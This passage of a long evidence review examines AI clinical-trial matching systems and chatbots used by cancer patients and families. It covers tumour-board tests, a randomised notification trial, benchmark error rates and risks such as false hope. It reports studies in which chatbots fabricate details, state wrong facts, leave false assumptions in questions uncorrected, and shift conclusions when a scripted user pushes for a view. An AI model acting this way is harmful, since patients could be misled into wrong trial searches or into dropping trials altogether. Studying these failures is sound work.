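The timer ran only while the clinicians were deciding about the trials, so it left out the time they spent reading the patient's notes and the time TrialGPT took to produce its report. The clinicians saved about 71 seconds per patient, or about two hours over 100 patients. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that coordinators at a Texas hospital needed about 20 minutes to review one patient's records for a single trial. If that is typical, cutting decision time by 55% may reduce total screening time only slightly.

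Users' opinions also suggest a modest saving. Thirteen clinical reviewers rated eight statements about TrialGPT 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement that it reduced review time got the lowest average, 3.85, while overall satisfaction averaged 4.54. The original TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study, but *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* points out that nobody has shown such a saving in routine work at a trial site.

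The clinicians were about equally accurate with and without help, but they made different mistakes. Fang and colleagues counted the most serious ones, in which a clearly ineligible patient got the top rating or an eligible patient got the bottom one.

| Who judged the 900 pairs | Agreement with the reference answers | Ineligible, but rated top | Eligible, but rated bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without TrialGPT | 94.2% | 14 | 2 |
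| Clinicians with TrialGPT | 94.0% | 1 | 4 |
| TrialGPT alone | 89.0% | 8 | 3 |

TrialGPT's help almost eliminated wrong approvals, but wrong rejections rose from two to four. With numbers this small, the increase may be due to chance, but it deserves attention in a larger study. Someone will probably notice a wrong approval at formal screening, whereas probably nobody will look again at the case of a patient who was wrongly rejected.

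#### Who decided the right answers?

The reference answers came partly from the reviews that Fang and colleagues were testing. Each pair had three verdicts, one from a clinician who had not seen TrialGPT's output and two from the timed experiment. If all three agreed, that verdict became the reference answer. Otherwise, a fourth clinician decided. The clinicians' 94% is probably too high because their own verdicts helped set the answers. The comparison between assisted and unassisted review is still reasonably fair, since both had this advantage. TrialGPT working alone did not, so the gap between 89% and 94% may be exaggerated.

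The two timed clinicians co-wrote the paper and knew when they had help. The French pancreatic cancer study by Claessens and co-authors was less open to this kind of bias, because the oncologists who set its reference answers were blinded and were not being tested.

#### High scores on short lists

Fang and colleagues also tested TrialGPT 2.0 on the notes of 188 other patients at four organisations: an NIH recruitment office, a charity for bile duct cancer, and cancer centres in Chicago and Pittsburgh. Clinicians reviewed up to ten of its top-rated trials for each patient. They judged the first suggestion worth recommending for 88% of patients, and at least one of the suggestions worth recommending for 91%. On average, 83% of a patient's suggestions were worth recommending.

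That 83% is far higher than the 13% at the Chicago review board that used TrialGPT on live cases. In the review of old notes, 144 of the 188 patients came from Pittsburgh, where staff had hand-picked a list of only 17 trials for radiotherapy patients. That review also used a looser definition of "recommended". A trial only had to be advisable for consideration, whereas in the live cases the board had to put it on its final list.

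### TrialGPT 2.0 at a tumour board

On the Chicago board, specialists discuss patients' cancers, including their genetic test results, and look for trials. From February to July 2026, staff searched for trials in their usual way, while TrialGPT 2.0 made its own list from the same case information. The specialists then reviewed both lists together and chose the final recommendations.

Staff's usual search produced at least one final recommendation for 11 of the 27 patients. Adding TrialGPT's suggestions raised that to 21. Of the 54 trials on the final lists, TrialGPT alone found 37, staff alone found 9, and both found 8.

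The extra trials also meant more reading for clinicians. Of TrialGPT's 339 suggestions, an average of almost 13 per patient, clinicians recommended 45, judged 282 eligible but not worth recommending, and rejected 12 as ineligible. They reviewed about 7.5 suggestions for each one they recommended. Fang and colleagues don't report how long this took.

The design also made some improvement almost inevitable, because a second list can only add to the trials staff have already found. A second person searching by hand would probably have added some trials too, as the Canadian navigators' very different results suggest. A fairer test would compare TrialGPT with a second human searcher. Even so, TrialGPT found a suitable trial for 10 of the 16 patients for whom staff had found none, which is a large gain for any second search.

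Fang and colleagues don't report that they hid each suggestion's source from the board. Specialists who knew which suggestions came from TrialGPT might have given them too much or too little credit. Staff may also have searched less thoroughly because they knew a computer was searching too. The two Chicago clinicians who led this part of the study are co-authors of the paper.

The study's most important gap is that it did not record whether doctors discussed the recommended trials with patients, or whether any patient agreed to take part, passed formal screening or enrolled. One patient referred in April died before the board met and is not among the 27 cases.

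Older studies of tumour boards give a rough idea of how many patients might enrol. *Strategies for increasing accrual in cancer clinical trials* describes a programme in North and South Carolina in which a board reviewed 191 patients who had had genetic tests. Of these, 43% consented to a trial and 28% enrolled, compared with 15% enrolment among patients who had only the tests. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the board may have reviewed patients who were already better candidates. At the board's 28% enrolment rate, about three of the ten additional Chicago patients would join a trial.

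AI matching has had little other testing in live tumour boards. Fang and colleagues describe the evidence from earlier tests in real clinics as limited and mostly about narrow tasks. They cite one of these few tests, a 2025 study by Gueguen and colleagues that evaluated automatic matching tools in a molecular tumour board.

#### When literal reading loses a good trial

In three of the 27 cases, staff supplied every trial on the final list. TrialGPT had applied the eligibility criteria literally, while the clinicians had considered what the same facts meant for the patient.

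- One was the lung cancer patient described earlier, whom TrialGPT excluded from a trial for people starting treatment because of chemotherapy that followed a misdiagnosis.
- Another patient's tumour had a biomarker that strongly matched a trial. The protocol required that the cancer had grown despite a particular drug, with no other treatment since then. The patient had received another treatment in between, so TrialGPT rejected the trial, but the clinicians still thought it worth discussing.
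- A third patient was frail and had serious illnesses, including advanced dementia. TrialGPT moved several biologically relevant trials down its list because the patient might not qualify, whereas the clinicians kept them as options.

TrialGPT was clearly wrong about the lung patient. The patient in the biomarker case did not meet the eligibility rule as written, and the trial's team might well have refused to make an exception. TrialGPT's caution about the frail patient is understandable, especially since the clinicians passed over other eligible trials because patients were too unwell for intensive treatment. Without enrolment data, nobody can tell whether the trials that looked suitable in the meeting were real opportunities for these patients.

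TrialGPT rates each trial from 0 to 100 and labels anything below 80 "Low Fit". A trial that fits well except for one debatable criterion can get the same label as hundreds of irrelevant ones. A separate list of trials for which the patient fails only one criterion would let a doctor review them.

### Local versions and commercial systems

Syed and colleagues rebuilt the original TrialGPT at UT Health San Antonio so it could start with one trial and search the hospital's records for patients. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model that runs on the hospital's own computers, so no patient data had to leave the hospital.

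The system was tested on one trial, for psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease, using the notes of 149 patients whom one specialist had seen. Reviewers found that 11 were eligible, and the specialist settled disagreements. The system found 9 of the 11 and wrongly selected 3 others. A staff member who screened for the trial reviewed 55 of the patients, including all 11 eligible ones, but found only 4 of the 11 and wrongly selected 1 other.

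The system found nine eligible patients and the screener found four, which is a large difference, but the study was very small. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of eligible patients found are 52% to 95% for the system and 15% to 65% for the screener, so they overlap. The system also had three false positives to the screener's one, although Syed and colleagues conclude that it finds more patients without increasing false positives.

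Of the three patients the system wrongly judged eligible, two had Lewy body disease, another form of dementia, which it mistook for Alzheimer's. The third had a heart problem that had recently worsened, and the protocol excluded such patients for their safety. A later check would probably catch this, but it shows why a person must review the list before anyone phones a patient. The two eligible patients the system missed scored about 1.7, below the cut-off of 2, so a slightly lower cut-off would have found them.

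At 20 minutes per patient, screening all 149 by hand would take about 50 hours. Setting up the system took about four hours of staff time, and checking the 12 patients it selected would take about four more at the same rate. This estimate relies on the coordinators' own reports of how long they take and leaves out maintenance, but the system could still save a lot of time because most patients need no human review.

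Commercial systems have been tested on far more patients. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes an evaluation, covering 3,804 patients, of a system that combines several AI agents with coded medical knowledge. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 (75%) of the 23,912 patient-trial pairs in the test. The median screening time fell from about 120 to about 30 minutes, including the clinicians' review. The evaluation, which Massive Bio describes as its own, did not measure enrolment or benefit to patients.

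CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap*, an article on this type of system, attributes 28% of errors to missing structured data, which often led the system to reject patients who qualified. It attributes another 18% to ambiguous or negative wording and 12% to text that software misread from scanned documents. Tests that use typed records of invented patients would not reveal these scanning errors.

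### From match to enrolment

Charles Jiang, an oncologist at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas, argues that the industry is solving the wrong problem. In *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem*, a commentary that ASCO AI in Oncology published in July 2026, he estimates that matching gets a patient "about 20% of the way" into a trial.

Suppose a system flags Joan as a possible match for a KRAS trial. Her oncologist still has to find out whether the right cohort is open, how long Joan must stop chemotherapy first, whether she needs a new biopsy and whom to call. The answers differ for every trial. Jiang adds that doctors in community practices do this work unpaid, while their income depends on how many patients they see. He wants products that tell the doctor what to order, whom to call and what to say to the patient that week.

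The 20% is Jiang's judgement, and the commentary gives no data for it. Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, make a similar argument from experience at a Jerusalem cancer centre that runs more than 120 trials. They report that a consent discussion usually takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Eligible patients may also refuse because their carers are exhausted, they fear being randomly assigned to a group, or they would rather spend their remaining time in other ways.

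#### The trial that found no effect

The main evidence is a randomised trial at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, described in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025). The trial included 20,707 patients whose solid tumours had been genetically tested. For two thirds of them, AI models read each new scan report and estimated whether the cancer had grown and whether the patient would soon change treatment. If both seemed likely, the patient's oncologist got an email listing trials that matched the tumour's genes.

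Over 17 months, 2.20% of the patients in the email group enrolled in a treatment trial, compared with 2.03% in the control group. The difference of 0.18 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 0.58, so the emails might have raised enrolment by up to 29% in relative terms, but a doubling like the one in heart failure is very unlikely. Among the 2,127 patients whom the models judged ready for a trial at least once, about 18% enrolled in each group.

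The trial provides little evidence about how well language models judge eligibility. Its AI predicted when a patient would need a new treatment, and separate software called MatchMiner matched trials to the tumour's genes. No automated step checked the other eligibility criteria. At the cut-off the team used, only 35% of the reports that the AI flagged were followed by a new treatment within 30 days. Oncologists agreed in 71% of survey responses that a new treatment was worth considering, but they answered only 12% of the emails.

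*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, which describes a prescreening system for phase 1 trials, offers another explanation, that the result was largely due to unsuitable emails. It bases this on a reviewer's rejection of 23% of emails for reasons such as uncontrolled brain metastases. But the reviewer checked emails for only half of the email group and stopped the unsuitable ones before they went out. If unsuitable emails had been the main problem, that half should have had more enrolments, and it did not.

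#### Why the two results differ

In the heart failure study, staff had more charts than they could read, so a faster first check removed a bottleneck. Recruitment navigators then phoned every patient. At Dana-Farber, oncologists could already search for matching trials with MatchMiner, and the email left all the remaining work to them. This difference fits Jiang's argument that a match is useful only if someone has time to act on it. But the studies also differed in disease, tool and what the trials required of patients, so comparing them can't prove this argument.

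The heart failure study also supports Jiang in another way, because more than 92% of the patients found eligible did not enrol. But it also shows that better matching can be worthwhile even when most patients are lost later. Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible for a trial, staff find 300 of them, and 8% of those enrol, giving 24 participants. If a tool doubles the number found to 600 and the later steps stay the same, 48 enrol. Doubling the enrolment rate to 16% would have the same effect. Because the number enrolled is the product of these steps, no fixed share of the shortfall can be attributed to matching, and a hospital should start with whichever step it can improve at the lowest cost.

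Contrary to Jiang, *TrialTriage* calls poor identification of eligible patients the dominant barrier. It cites studies in which 55% to 80% of eligible patients agreed to join when invited, and others in which about a quarter of those who reached formal screening failed it. If those rates held everywhere, about 41% to 60% of the eligible patients whom staff invited would enrol. The rate of 7% to 8% in heart failure was far lower, perhaps because strangers phoned people who had not been looking for a trial. Joan's situation is very different because her treatment has just stopped working and the invitation would come from her own oncologist.

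#### TrialMatch in routine use

The next evidence may come from TrialMatch, a free tool for oncologists that the National Cancer Institute funded. *NCI launches AI tool to help match patients to clinical trials* (The Cancer Letter, 2026) reports that the institute's director, Anthony Letai, announced the tool in September. Mednet, an online community, hosts it. About two thirds of its oncologists work in community practices, where Jiang thinks the unpaid work is hardest to fit in.

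TrialMatch also shows trials to oncologists who aren't searching for one. According to SWOG, the cancer trials network testing the tool, relevant trials appear beside Mednet's collection of more than 22,000 clinical questions answered by experts. A doctor who looks up a treatment question may therefore see a trial while still deciding what to do. Yaacov and colleagues recommend a similar approach, but they would show the trials in the patient's electronic record.

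SWOG's six-month study is meant to show whether TrialMatch makes oncologists more aware of relevant trials and whether they refer more patients. It will combine surveys from before and after doctors use the tool with data on Mednet use and on enrolment in trials supported by the National Cancer Institute. SWOG's announcement doesn't mention a randomised control group, so it may be hard to tell whether the tool caused any rise in referrals. The survey invitations will go to SWOG investigators who are active on Mednet, who probably know more about trials than most community oncologists.

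## How well do the tools work when patients and families use them?

Patients and families probably get worse results than clinical staff, because they know fewer of the medical details and nobody checks the answer before they act on it. There is little direct evidence. In the closest study, researchers, rather than patients, ran TrialGPT on online descriptions of patients, who seemed eligible for about seven of the first ten trials it suggested. In other studies, researchers tested chatbots on patients' general questions about cancer or watched members of the public use them for other medical problems.

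### How many patients ask a chatbot?

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of patients' questions about cancer, cites a 2024 survey in which 32.6% of patients asked language models for advice. That figure covers all kinds of medical advice, so the share who asked about trials was presumably smaller. The survey is also two years old, and chatbots have many more users now.

*How to make AI your advocate and find clinical trials* (Komando, 2026) offers a ready-made prompt for patients who want to use a chatbot to find trials. Komando was answering a caller to her US radio show who was a year into cancer treatment. With the prompt, patients tell the chatbot their cancer type, stage, earlier treatments and location, and ask which trials might fit and what to search for on ClinicalTrials.gov and the National Cancer Institute's website. Komando sensibly sends people to the registry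 and advises them to take every lead to their care team. But the prompt leaves out biomarkers, laboratory results and other illnesses, any of which can rule a patient out.

### What a family may leave out

A hospital's trial-matching system can read pathology reports, test results and treatment dates in the patient's record. Joan's daughter has only what Joan remembers and any letters in the house. Connecting Joan's medical records to a chatbot would help if they include the laboratory's genetic report.

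Suppose the daughter types, "My mum is 61 and has colon cancer that has spread to her liver. Which trials could she join?" The chatbot suggests two invented trials, A and B. The suggestions change as the daughter adds one fact at a time.

| What the daughter has added | Trial A: no earlier chemotherapy for metastatic cancer | Trial B: only tumours without a KRAS mutation | Trial C: only tumours with the KRAS mutation G12D |
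|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Suggested | Suggested | Not suggested |
| "She had chemo for the liver tumours and it has stopped working" | Ruled out | Suggested | Not suggested |
| "The tumour has a KRAS mutation" | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| "The letter says G12D" | Ruled out | Ruled out | Suggested |

The first answer is a reasonable reply to the first question, but it lists two trials that are wrong for Joan and omits the right one. The trial numbers could all be genuine, and the daughter would notice the problem in the registry records only if she knew that her mother's KRAS result mattered.

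A chatbot can avoid some of this by asking for the missing facts. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots on questions about pancreatic cancer, reproduces a good example from GPT-5, an answer about trials for someone with stage IV disease whose chemotherapy had stopped working. The answer described types of trial and ways to search for them, but gave no NCT numbers. It also listed the genetic results to ask for, including the exact KRAS mutation, and ended with a request for the patient's age, region, level of activity, earlier chemotherapy with dates, genetic results and any laboratory problems.

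A trial coordinator would want most of the same information. But the test ended after one answer from one model, so it doesn't show whether a family would find the details or how good the next answer would be.

When a family supplies details over several messages, the chatbot also needs to keep track of them. Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026), in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, reviewed eight studies of chatbots designed for continuing conversations. Only two studies described a way for the chatbot to remember what the user had written earlier, and none tested how well it did so.

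The other big difference is that a family gets the list before anyone has reviewed it. Specialists at the Chicago tumour board recommended only 13% of TrialGPT 2.0's suggestions. Joan's daughter would have to make that selection herself, or persuade a busy oncologist to do it.

### The same model with and without a lay user

The strongest evidence that the user matters comes from a randomised study of medical symptoms with 1,298 participants in the UK (Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Nature Medicine, 2026). The models did much better on their own than when members of the public used them. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), Yun, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that vague or incomplete questions are the likely reason for the gap.

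The study used older models and didn't involve trials, so the gap may be a different size when people use current models to find trials. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts, but finding a trial usually requires more exact information than describing a symptom does. Joan's daughter can describe her mother's pain without medical training, but she would need test results to report Joan's creatinine clearance or KRAS mutation status.

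ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking scored 43% on NIH-TrialBench, where experts wrote the patient descriptions and researchers typed the instructions. A relative writing from memory would probably get worse results.

### TrialGPT on patient cases posted online

*Recommending Clinical Trials for Online Patient Cases using Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested the original TrialGPT on 50 cases from 2024. Half were case reports that doctors published in medical journals. The other half were Reddit posts, 15 from a forum where people ask doctors questions and 10 from forums on cancer and rare diseases.

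TrialGPT, running on GPT-4o, searched about 23,000 studies recruiting in the United States and ranked ten for each patient. For comparison, the team had GPT-4o write a search query from each case and entered it in the conditions field of ClinicalTrials.gov. A researcher with biomedical training judged whether each patient was eligible for each trial and could benefit from it, and a second researcher checked the judgments.

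On average, patients were eligible for 75.7% of TrialGPT's suggestions and 29.7% of those from the keyword search. The paper's "46%" improvement is the difference in percentage points. TrialGPT's share was about two and a half times as high as the keyword search's.

Those averages give equal weight to the case reports and each of the three Reddit forums, although two of the forums had only five patients each. If every patient counts equally, the figures become 78% and 26%. The table gives the results this way for the two main sources.

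| Source of the cases | Suggestions the patient was eligible for: TrialGPT | Same: keyword search | Patients with at least one beneficial trial in the first ten: TrialGPT | Same: keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 published case reports | 82% | 21% | 80% | 48% |
| 25 Reddit posts | 74% | 31% | 68% | 52% |

The Reddit row is more useful for families. TrialGPT still had a large lead on eligibility with these posts. Its lead in finding a beneficial trial was much smaller, at 17 patients to 13, and could easily be due to chance. The paper also contradicts itself, elsewhere describing the keyword search as slightly better at finding beneficial trials for the Reddit cases.

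A patient can be eligible for most of the trials on a list and still find none of them useful. Chan and colleagues counted a trial as beneficial only if it tested a treatment under controlled conditions and offered access to a new therapy that could help the patient directly. Their 23,000 studies included observational studies, which follow people without assigning them a treatment. These often have few entry conditions, so they may account for some of the suggestions that patients were eligible for but that did not count as beneficial.

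The keyword search was an imperfect stand-in for a family's own search. Chan and colleagues point out that few patients would write such elaborate queries, so it may have done better than a typical family would. But it used only the names of conditions and found no trials for two of the patients, whereas a person who got no results would probably change the wording and try again.

The eligibility figures may also be too high. The posts often lacked details needed to check the criteria, which made it hard to establish whether a patient qualified. The two researchers agreed on 96.4% of TrialGPT's suggestions, but they didn't judge independently, because the second was checking the first one's work. The Reddit posts also averaged about 430 words, which is far more information than a chatbot gets from someone who types a single sentence.

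The team tried to check the results with people who knew the patients or the trials, though only for the case reports. Two clinicians picked the 20 most promising matches, and the team contacted the 20 trial organisers and 12 report authors. Three organisers and one author replied. The author agreed that the patient was eligible and found the suggestion helpful. The organisers' replies ranged from calling a match highly relevant to finding the patient ineligible, despite the clinicians' preselection. Chan and colleagues describe the feedback as positive, but four replies are too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

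No patient used TrialGPT in this study, and the team did not contact anyone who had posted on Reddit. The study shows that a trial-matching system can get useful results from a long description in a patient's own words, but not how well patients would do with the system or with an ordinary chatbot.

### Factual errors in answers to patients

PanCanBench uses questions that patients and relatives sent to the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a US charity. Zhao and colleagues gave 282 of these questions to 22 models. Cancer doctors in specialist training wrote a marking scheme for each question, with 3,130 criteria in all, and GPT-5 marked the answers. On 40 questions that two of the doctors also marked, GPT-5's marks matched the doctors' marks about as closely as the two doctors' marks matched each other.

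The scores measured how complete each answer was. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 82.3%, followed by Grok-4 at 80.4% and GPT-5 at 78.4%. The lowest score was 46.5%.

Zhao and colleagues checked for factual errors separately. They had a model split each answer into individual claims, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked using web search. A claim counted as wrong only if both judged it wrong. The share of answers with at least one wrong claim ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

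The method seems fairly reliable, since it matched a manual review on 95 of 100 answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was both a judge and one of the two models with the fewest errors. If it had learned something false, it could make that error in its own answer and then miss it when judging.

More complete answers weren't necessarily more accurate. The top scorer, o3, made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models. This may be partly because longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong.

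If each answer has a 6% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a family that asks ten questions has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of getting at least one answer with an error. Many of the errors would be minor, but others could misdirect a trial search. For example, Llama-3.1-8B described stage III pancreatic cancer as cancer that has spread to distant organs, which is the definition of stage IV. A relative who relied on that description could search for trials for the wrong stage.

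PanCanBench's questions ranged from diet to pain relief, and the largest group, 28%, concerned supportive and palliative care. The benchmark is therefore not a test of finding trials, although the treatment and clinical trials category was one of the two where models failed most. Newer models have come out since.

#### Does web search help?

Turning on web search did not improve the answers when Zhao and colleagues tested it on 40 questions whose marking schemes called for references. GPT-5's average score fell from 73.8% to 72.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 66.8% to 63.9%, but both drops were small enough to be chance.

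One reason was that models using search sometimes left out things they had covered without it. Asked about clinical trials, for example, one model explained the trial phases when search was off but didn't mention them when it was on. The models also differed in the quality of their sources. When a marking criterion required a reference, GPT-5 gave a suitable one 83% of the time, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

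These scores measured completeness. The comparison did not count factual errors with and without search, or test whether search helped the models find open trials. A chatbot can't get a trial's current status from memory, so Joan's daughter should still use web search when she looks for trials.

#### Questions about trials

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models to Answer Patient-Facing Clinical Trial Questions*, by Gallifant and colleagues, compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.2. A researcher's post about the study, reproduced in OncoDaily's *Cristiane D Bergerot*, reports that 14.5% of responses were fabricated.

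The post doesn't define a fabricated response or specify whether the 14.5% rate covers both models or only one. The rate could include any kind of invented detail, so it isn't necessarily the rate of false trial numbers. Both models are also old.

### How much does the wording matter?

A worried relative may ask a question in a way that suggests the answer. Yun and colleagues tested whether such wording changes what models conclude. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments, using templates such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both versions using the same summaries of published trials. Another model judged whether the two answers reached the same conclusion.

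When the wording of a question changed, the models' conclusions agreed for 72.0% of the pairs. When the models answered an identical, positively worded question twice, their conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time, so changing the wording lowered agreement by only about four percentage points. Some of the disagreement between repeated answers may have come from the model that judged them.

The effect was larger in conversations where a scripted user repeatedly favored or opposed the treatment, mentioning a friend's experience and online testimonials and then announcing a decision to take or avoid it. Agreement was 78.4% when the models went through the same positive conversation twice and 70.7% when one conversation was positive and the other negative. For single questions, the figures were 75.4% and 72.4%.

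Asking questions in plain rather than medical language made no significant difference. That is good news for families, but the test was easier than a real search because Yun and colleagues had already chosen the evidence. A chatbot that has to find its own sources may find different ones when the question is less precise. One of the technical questions was about radiotherapy or chemotherapy for uterine carcinosarcoma, a rare cancer. The plain version was "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" That version leaves out the specific treatment and the type of tumour, and a trial search needs both.

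Yun and colleagues cite earlier work that is consistent with this. When GPT-4 looked up its own sources, those sources fully supported its answers to only 30% of the public's questions. It did better with questions from medical experts.

Joan's daughter could ask in one chat why a trial might suit her mother and in another why it might exclude her. If the answers conflict, she can check the registry record or ask the trial coordinator. She still has to check if they agree, because both could contain the same mistake.

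### False assumptions in the question

A patient's question can also take a false belief for granted. Zhu and colleagues noticed this problem when three cancer doctors rated answers to 25 real questions from CancerCare, a US support organisation, without knowing who or what had written them. The doctors gave GPT-4-Turbo an average of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the organisation's social workers, but they also noticed that the models often answered a question without correcting the false belief in it.

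In one example from the study, the child of a 70-year-old woman with advanced lymphoma asked the model what to expect. The woman's companions had told her that nobody would treat it at that stage. The model described palliative care, although doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

The same thing could happen with trials. Joan's daughter might write, "Mum can't risk getting a placebo in a trial, so what else is left?" A chatbot could reply with an accurate list of standard treatments and never mention that placebos are rare in cancer treatment trials. The family would then give up on trials because of a mistake the chatbot could easily have corrected.

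Zhu and colleagues tested whether models correct false beliefs in cancer patients' questions. They collected 994 common myths about cancer and had models turn them into questions a patient might ask. They kept questions that a model had failed to handle properly, and doctors checked the final 585. In the first version of the study, no model fully corrected more than 30% of the false beliefs, and GPT-4o fully corrected 5.8%.

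In a later version, Zhu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. None scored above 43%, so the problem continued in newer models. These rates don't measure how often chatbots miss false beliefs in everyday questions, because the team had selected questions that earlier models got wrong.

With the best instructions to watch for false assumptions, the models' accuracy on the difficult questions rose to 80%. However, they also reported false assumptions in 41% of 150 questions that had none, and their scores on other medical tests fell by 10% in relative terms.

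Those false alarms would matter a great deal if most questions contain no false beliefs. If 10 out of 100 questions contained one, a model with these error rates would correct 8 of them and wrongly challenge about 37 of the other 90. Fewer than one in five of its corrections would be justified, and families might soon learn to ignore them.

### From a chatbot's suggestion to enrolment

None of these studies followed patients from a chatbot's suggestion to enrolment in a trial. Chan and colleagues came closest by contacting trial organisers, but they didn't measure whether anyone joined.

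Research on chatbots built for cancer patients is at an even earlier stage. The review by Jeong and colleagues covered eight studies published from January 2022 to January 2026. Most described prototypes, and only one had a control group. The chatbots mainly offered information or emotional support, and none was designed primarily to find trials.

These studies therefore can't show what share of chatbot suggestions lead to a phone call, a screening visit or a place in a trial. Trial coordinators could start to find out by asking each caller whether a chatbot suggested the trial and recording whether the caller was eligible.

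## How can a bad recommendation harm a patient or family?

There seems to be no published case of a patient being harmed because a chatbot or trial-matching system suggested the wrong trial. This is weak reassurance, because no study has followed patients from a chatbot's suggestion to enrolment. Patients and families have lost savings, time and, in three cases, most of their sight through clinics they found without a chatbot. A chatbot could lead others to the same clinics.

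### How an error becomes a harm

| What goes wrong | Possible harm to Joan | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The trial is closed or unsuitable | Weeks of calls, travel and tests for nothing | Plausible: registry errors are common, but nobody seems to have counted wasted journeys |
| The answer makes a place sound certain | She puts off standard treatment or palliative care | Plausible |
| The answer presents an experiment as a treatment | False hope | Documented in trial participants, but not traced to chatbots |
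| The answer leaves out a suitable trial | She loses a chance of benefit | Tests show the omissions, but not what they cost patients |
| A clinic that charges looks like an ordinary trial | Debt or injury | Documented in people who did not use a chatbot |
| Her daughter shares medical details with the wrong company | Loss of privacy | Plausible |

Lost time matters most to people who have little left. *Clinical outcome and prognostic factors for Asian patients in Phase I clinical trials* followed 414 people in phase 1 cancer trials in Singapore. Half died within about 10 months and 17.4% within 90 days, although almost all had been fairly fit. If Joan had the same outlook, three weeks spent pursuing a trial that turned out to be closed would take up about 7% of the time she could expect to live.

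A bad recommendation can also delay Joan's treatment. Suppose she puts off her next standard drug because a trial requires 28 days without chemotherapy. If the site then turns her down, her cancer has gone untreated for a month. She could have palliative care during that time to relieve pain and other symptoms, but a family focused on a trial may not think to ask for it. Calling the trial site before she changes her treatment would prevent most of this harm.

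The privacy risk exists even when the answer is correct. Privacy law and the chatbot company's own terms determine what it may do with the medical details in a question about Joan. If the chatbot sends Joan's daughter to another company's enquiry form and she fills it in, that company gets the same details.

### Therapeutic misconception

False hope about trials often comes from misunderstanding what a trial is for. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named this "therapeutic misconception" in 1982, after interviewing people in several psychiatric studies. Many could describe randomisation in general but did not believe it would decide their own treatment. According to *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, one participant who was asked how their treatment would be chosen replied "I hope it isn't by chance" and expected to receive whatever medication they needed. In *False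 hopes and best data*, Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues later used examples from psychiatric research to explore the ethical problem this misunderstanding creates for consent.

*Clinical Trials and Medical Care* quotes their definition, in which a person with the misconception "inaccurately attributes therapeutic intent to research procedures". Joan's oncologist chooses a drug and dose to suit her, but a trial's protocol fixes most of these choices to answer a scientific question. It may also restrict her other medicines and require biopsies that don't benefit her.

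In many phase 1 trials, researchers give a low dose to a few patients, then a higher dose to the next few, until the side effects become too severe. Joan's dose would depend on when she joined. She might get too little of the drug to affect her tumour if she joined early, or a dose that proves too toxic if she joined late.

Joan could understand all of this and still hope that the drug works. Her hope would be a misconception only if it rested on a false belief about how the trial works or how likely it is to help. A chatbot could easily encourage such a belief by writing that a trial "treats people with your mutation". *The Development of Delta*, which describes a decision aid for families of children with cancer, cites evidence that parents and young people already overestimate the benefit of early-phase trials.

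Explaining how a trial differs from ordinary treatment doesn't necessarily put people off. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* describes a randomised test of an educational video, using hypothetical trials. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* reports that the video reduced the misconception without making people less willing to take part. People may react differently when the trial is real and they are ill, but a chatbot could easily include a short explanation.

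### What early-phase trials offer

How much hope is reasonable depends partly on the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount or disappears. Markman (2008) objected in *Further evidence of clinical benefit associated with participation in phase I oncology trials* that critics of phase 1 trials were quoting old response rates of less than 5% or 6%. More recent figures support that objection.

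The National Cancer Institute's *Phase 1 cancer clinical trials benefit participants* describes an analysis of two decades of the institute's phase 1 trials for solid tumours. The response rate rose from 9.6% in 2000–2005 to 18.0% in 2013–2019. Over the whole period, 0.7% of patients died from the treatment and 8.0% died from any cause during treatment. Joan shouldn't count on an 18% chance of a response, though, because the response rate for colon cancer was low and did not improve.

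*Expansion cohorts in phase 1 oncology trials* (Herrero Colomina, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a mean response rate of 20.2% for solid tumours and 46.8% for blood cancers in trials published from 2019 to 2023. Tumours of the brain and nervous system were among those with the lowest rates. These figures come from the later part of phase 1 trials, when researchers give more patients a dose they have already chosen. Someone who joins at the start, on a lower dose, may be less likely to respond.

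*Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients Participating in Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Rami, Bona and colleagues, 2025) reports results from one large Boston centre between 2011 and 2019. In a child's first phase 1 trial, the response rate was 27.6% overall and 21% for brain tumours (15 of 71). An earlier meta-analysis of many trials, *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, found a response rate of 3.2% for solid tumours, so the Boston results may not apply elsewhere.

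Patients who respond to a treatment don't always live longer. Half of the Boston treatments lasted no more than a month and a half, and median survival after joining a first trial was 13.1 months. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how long these children would have lived outside a trial.

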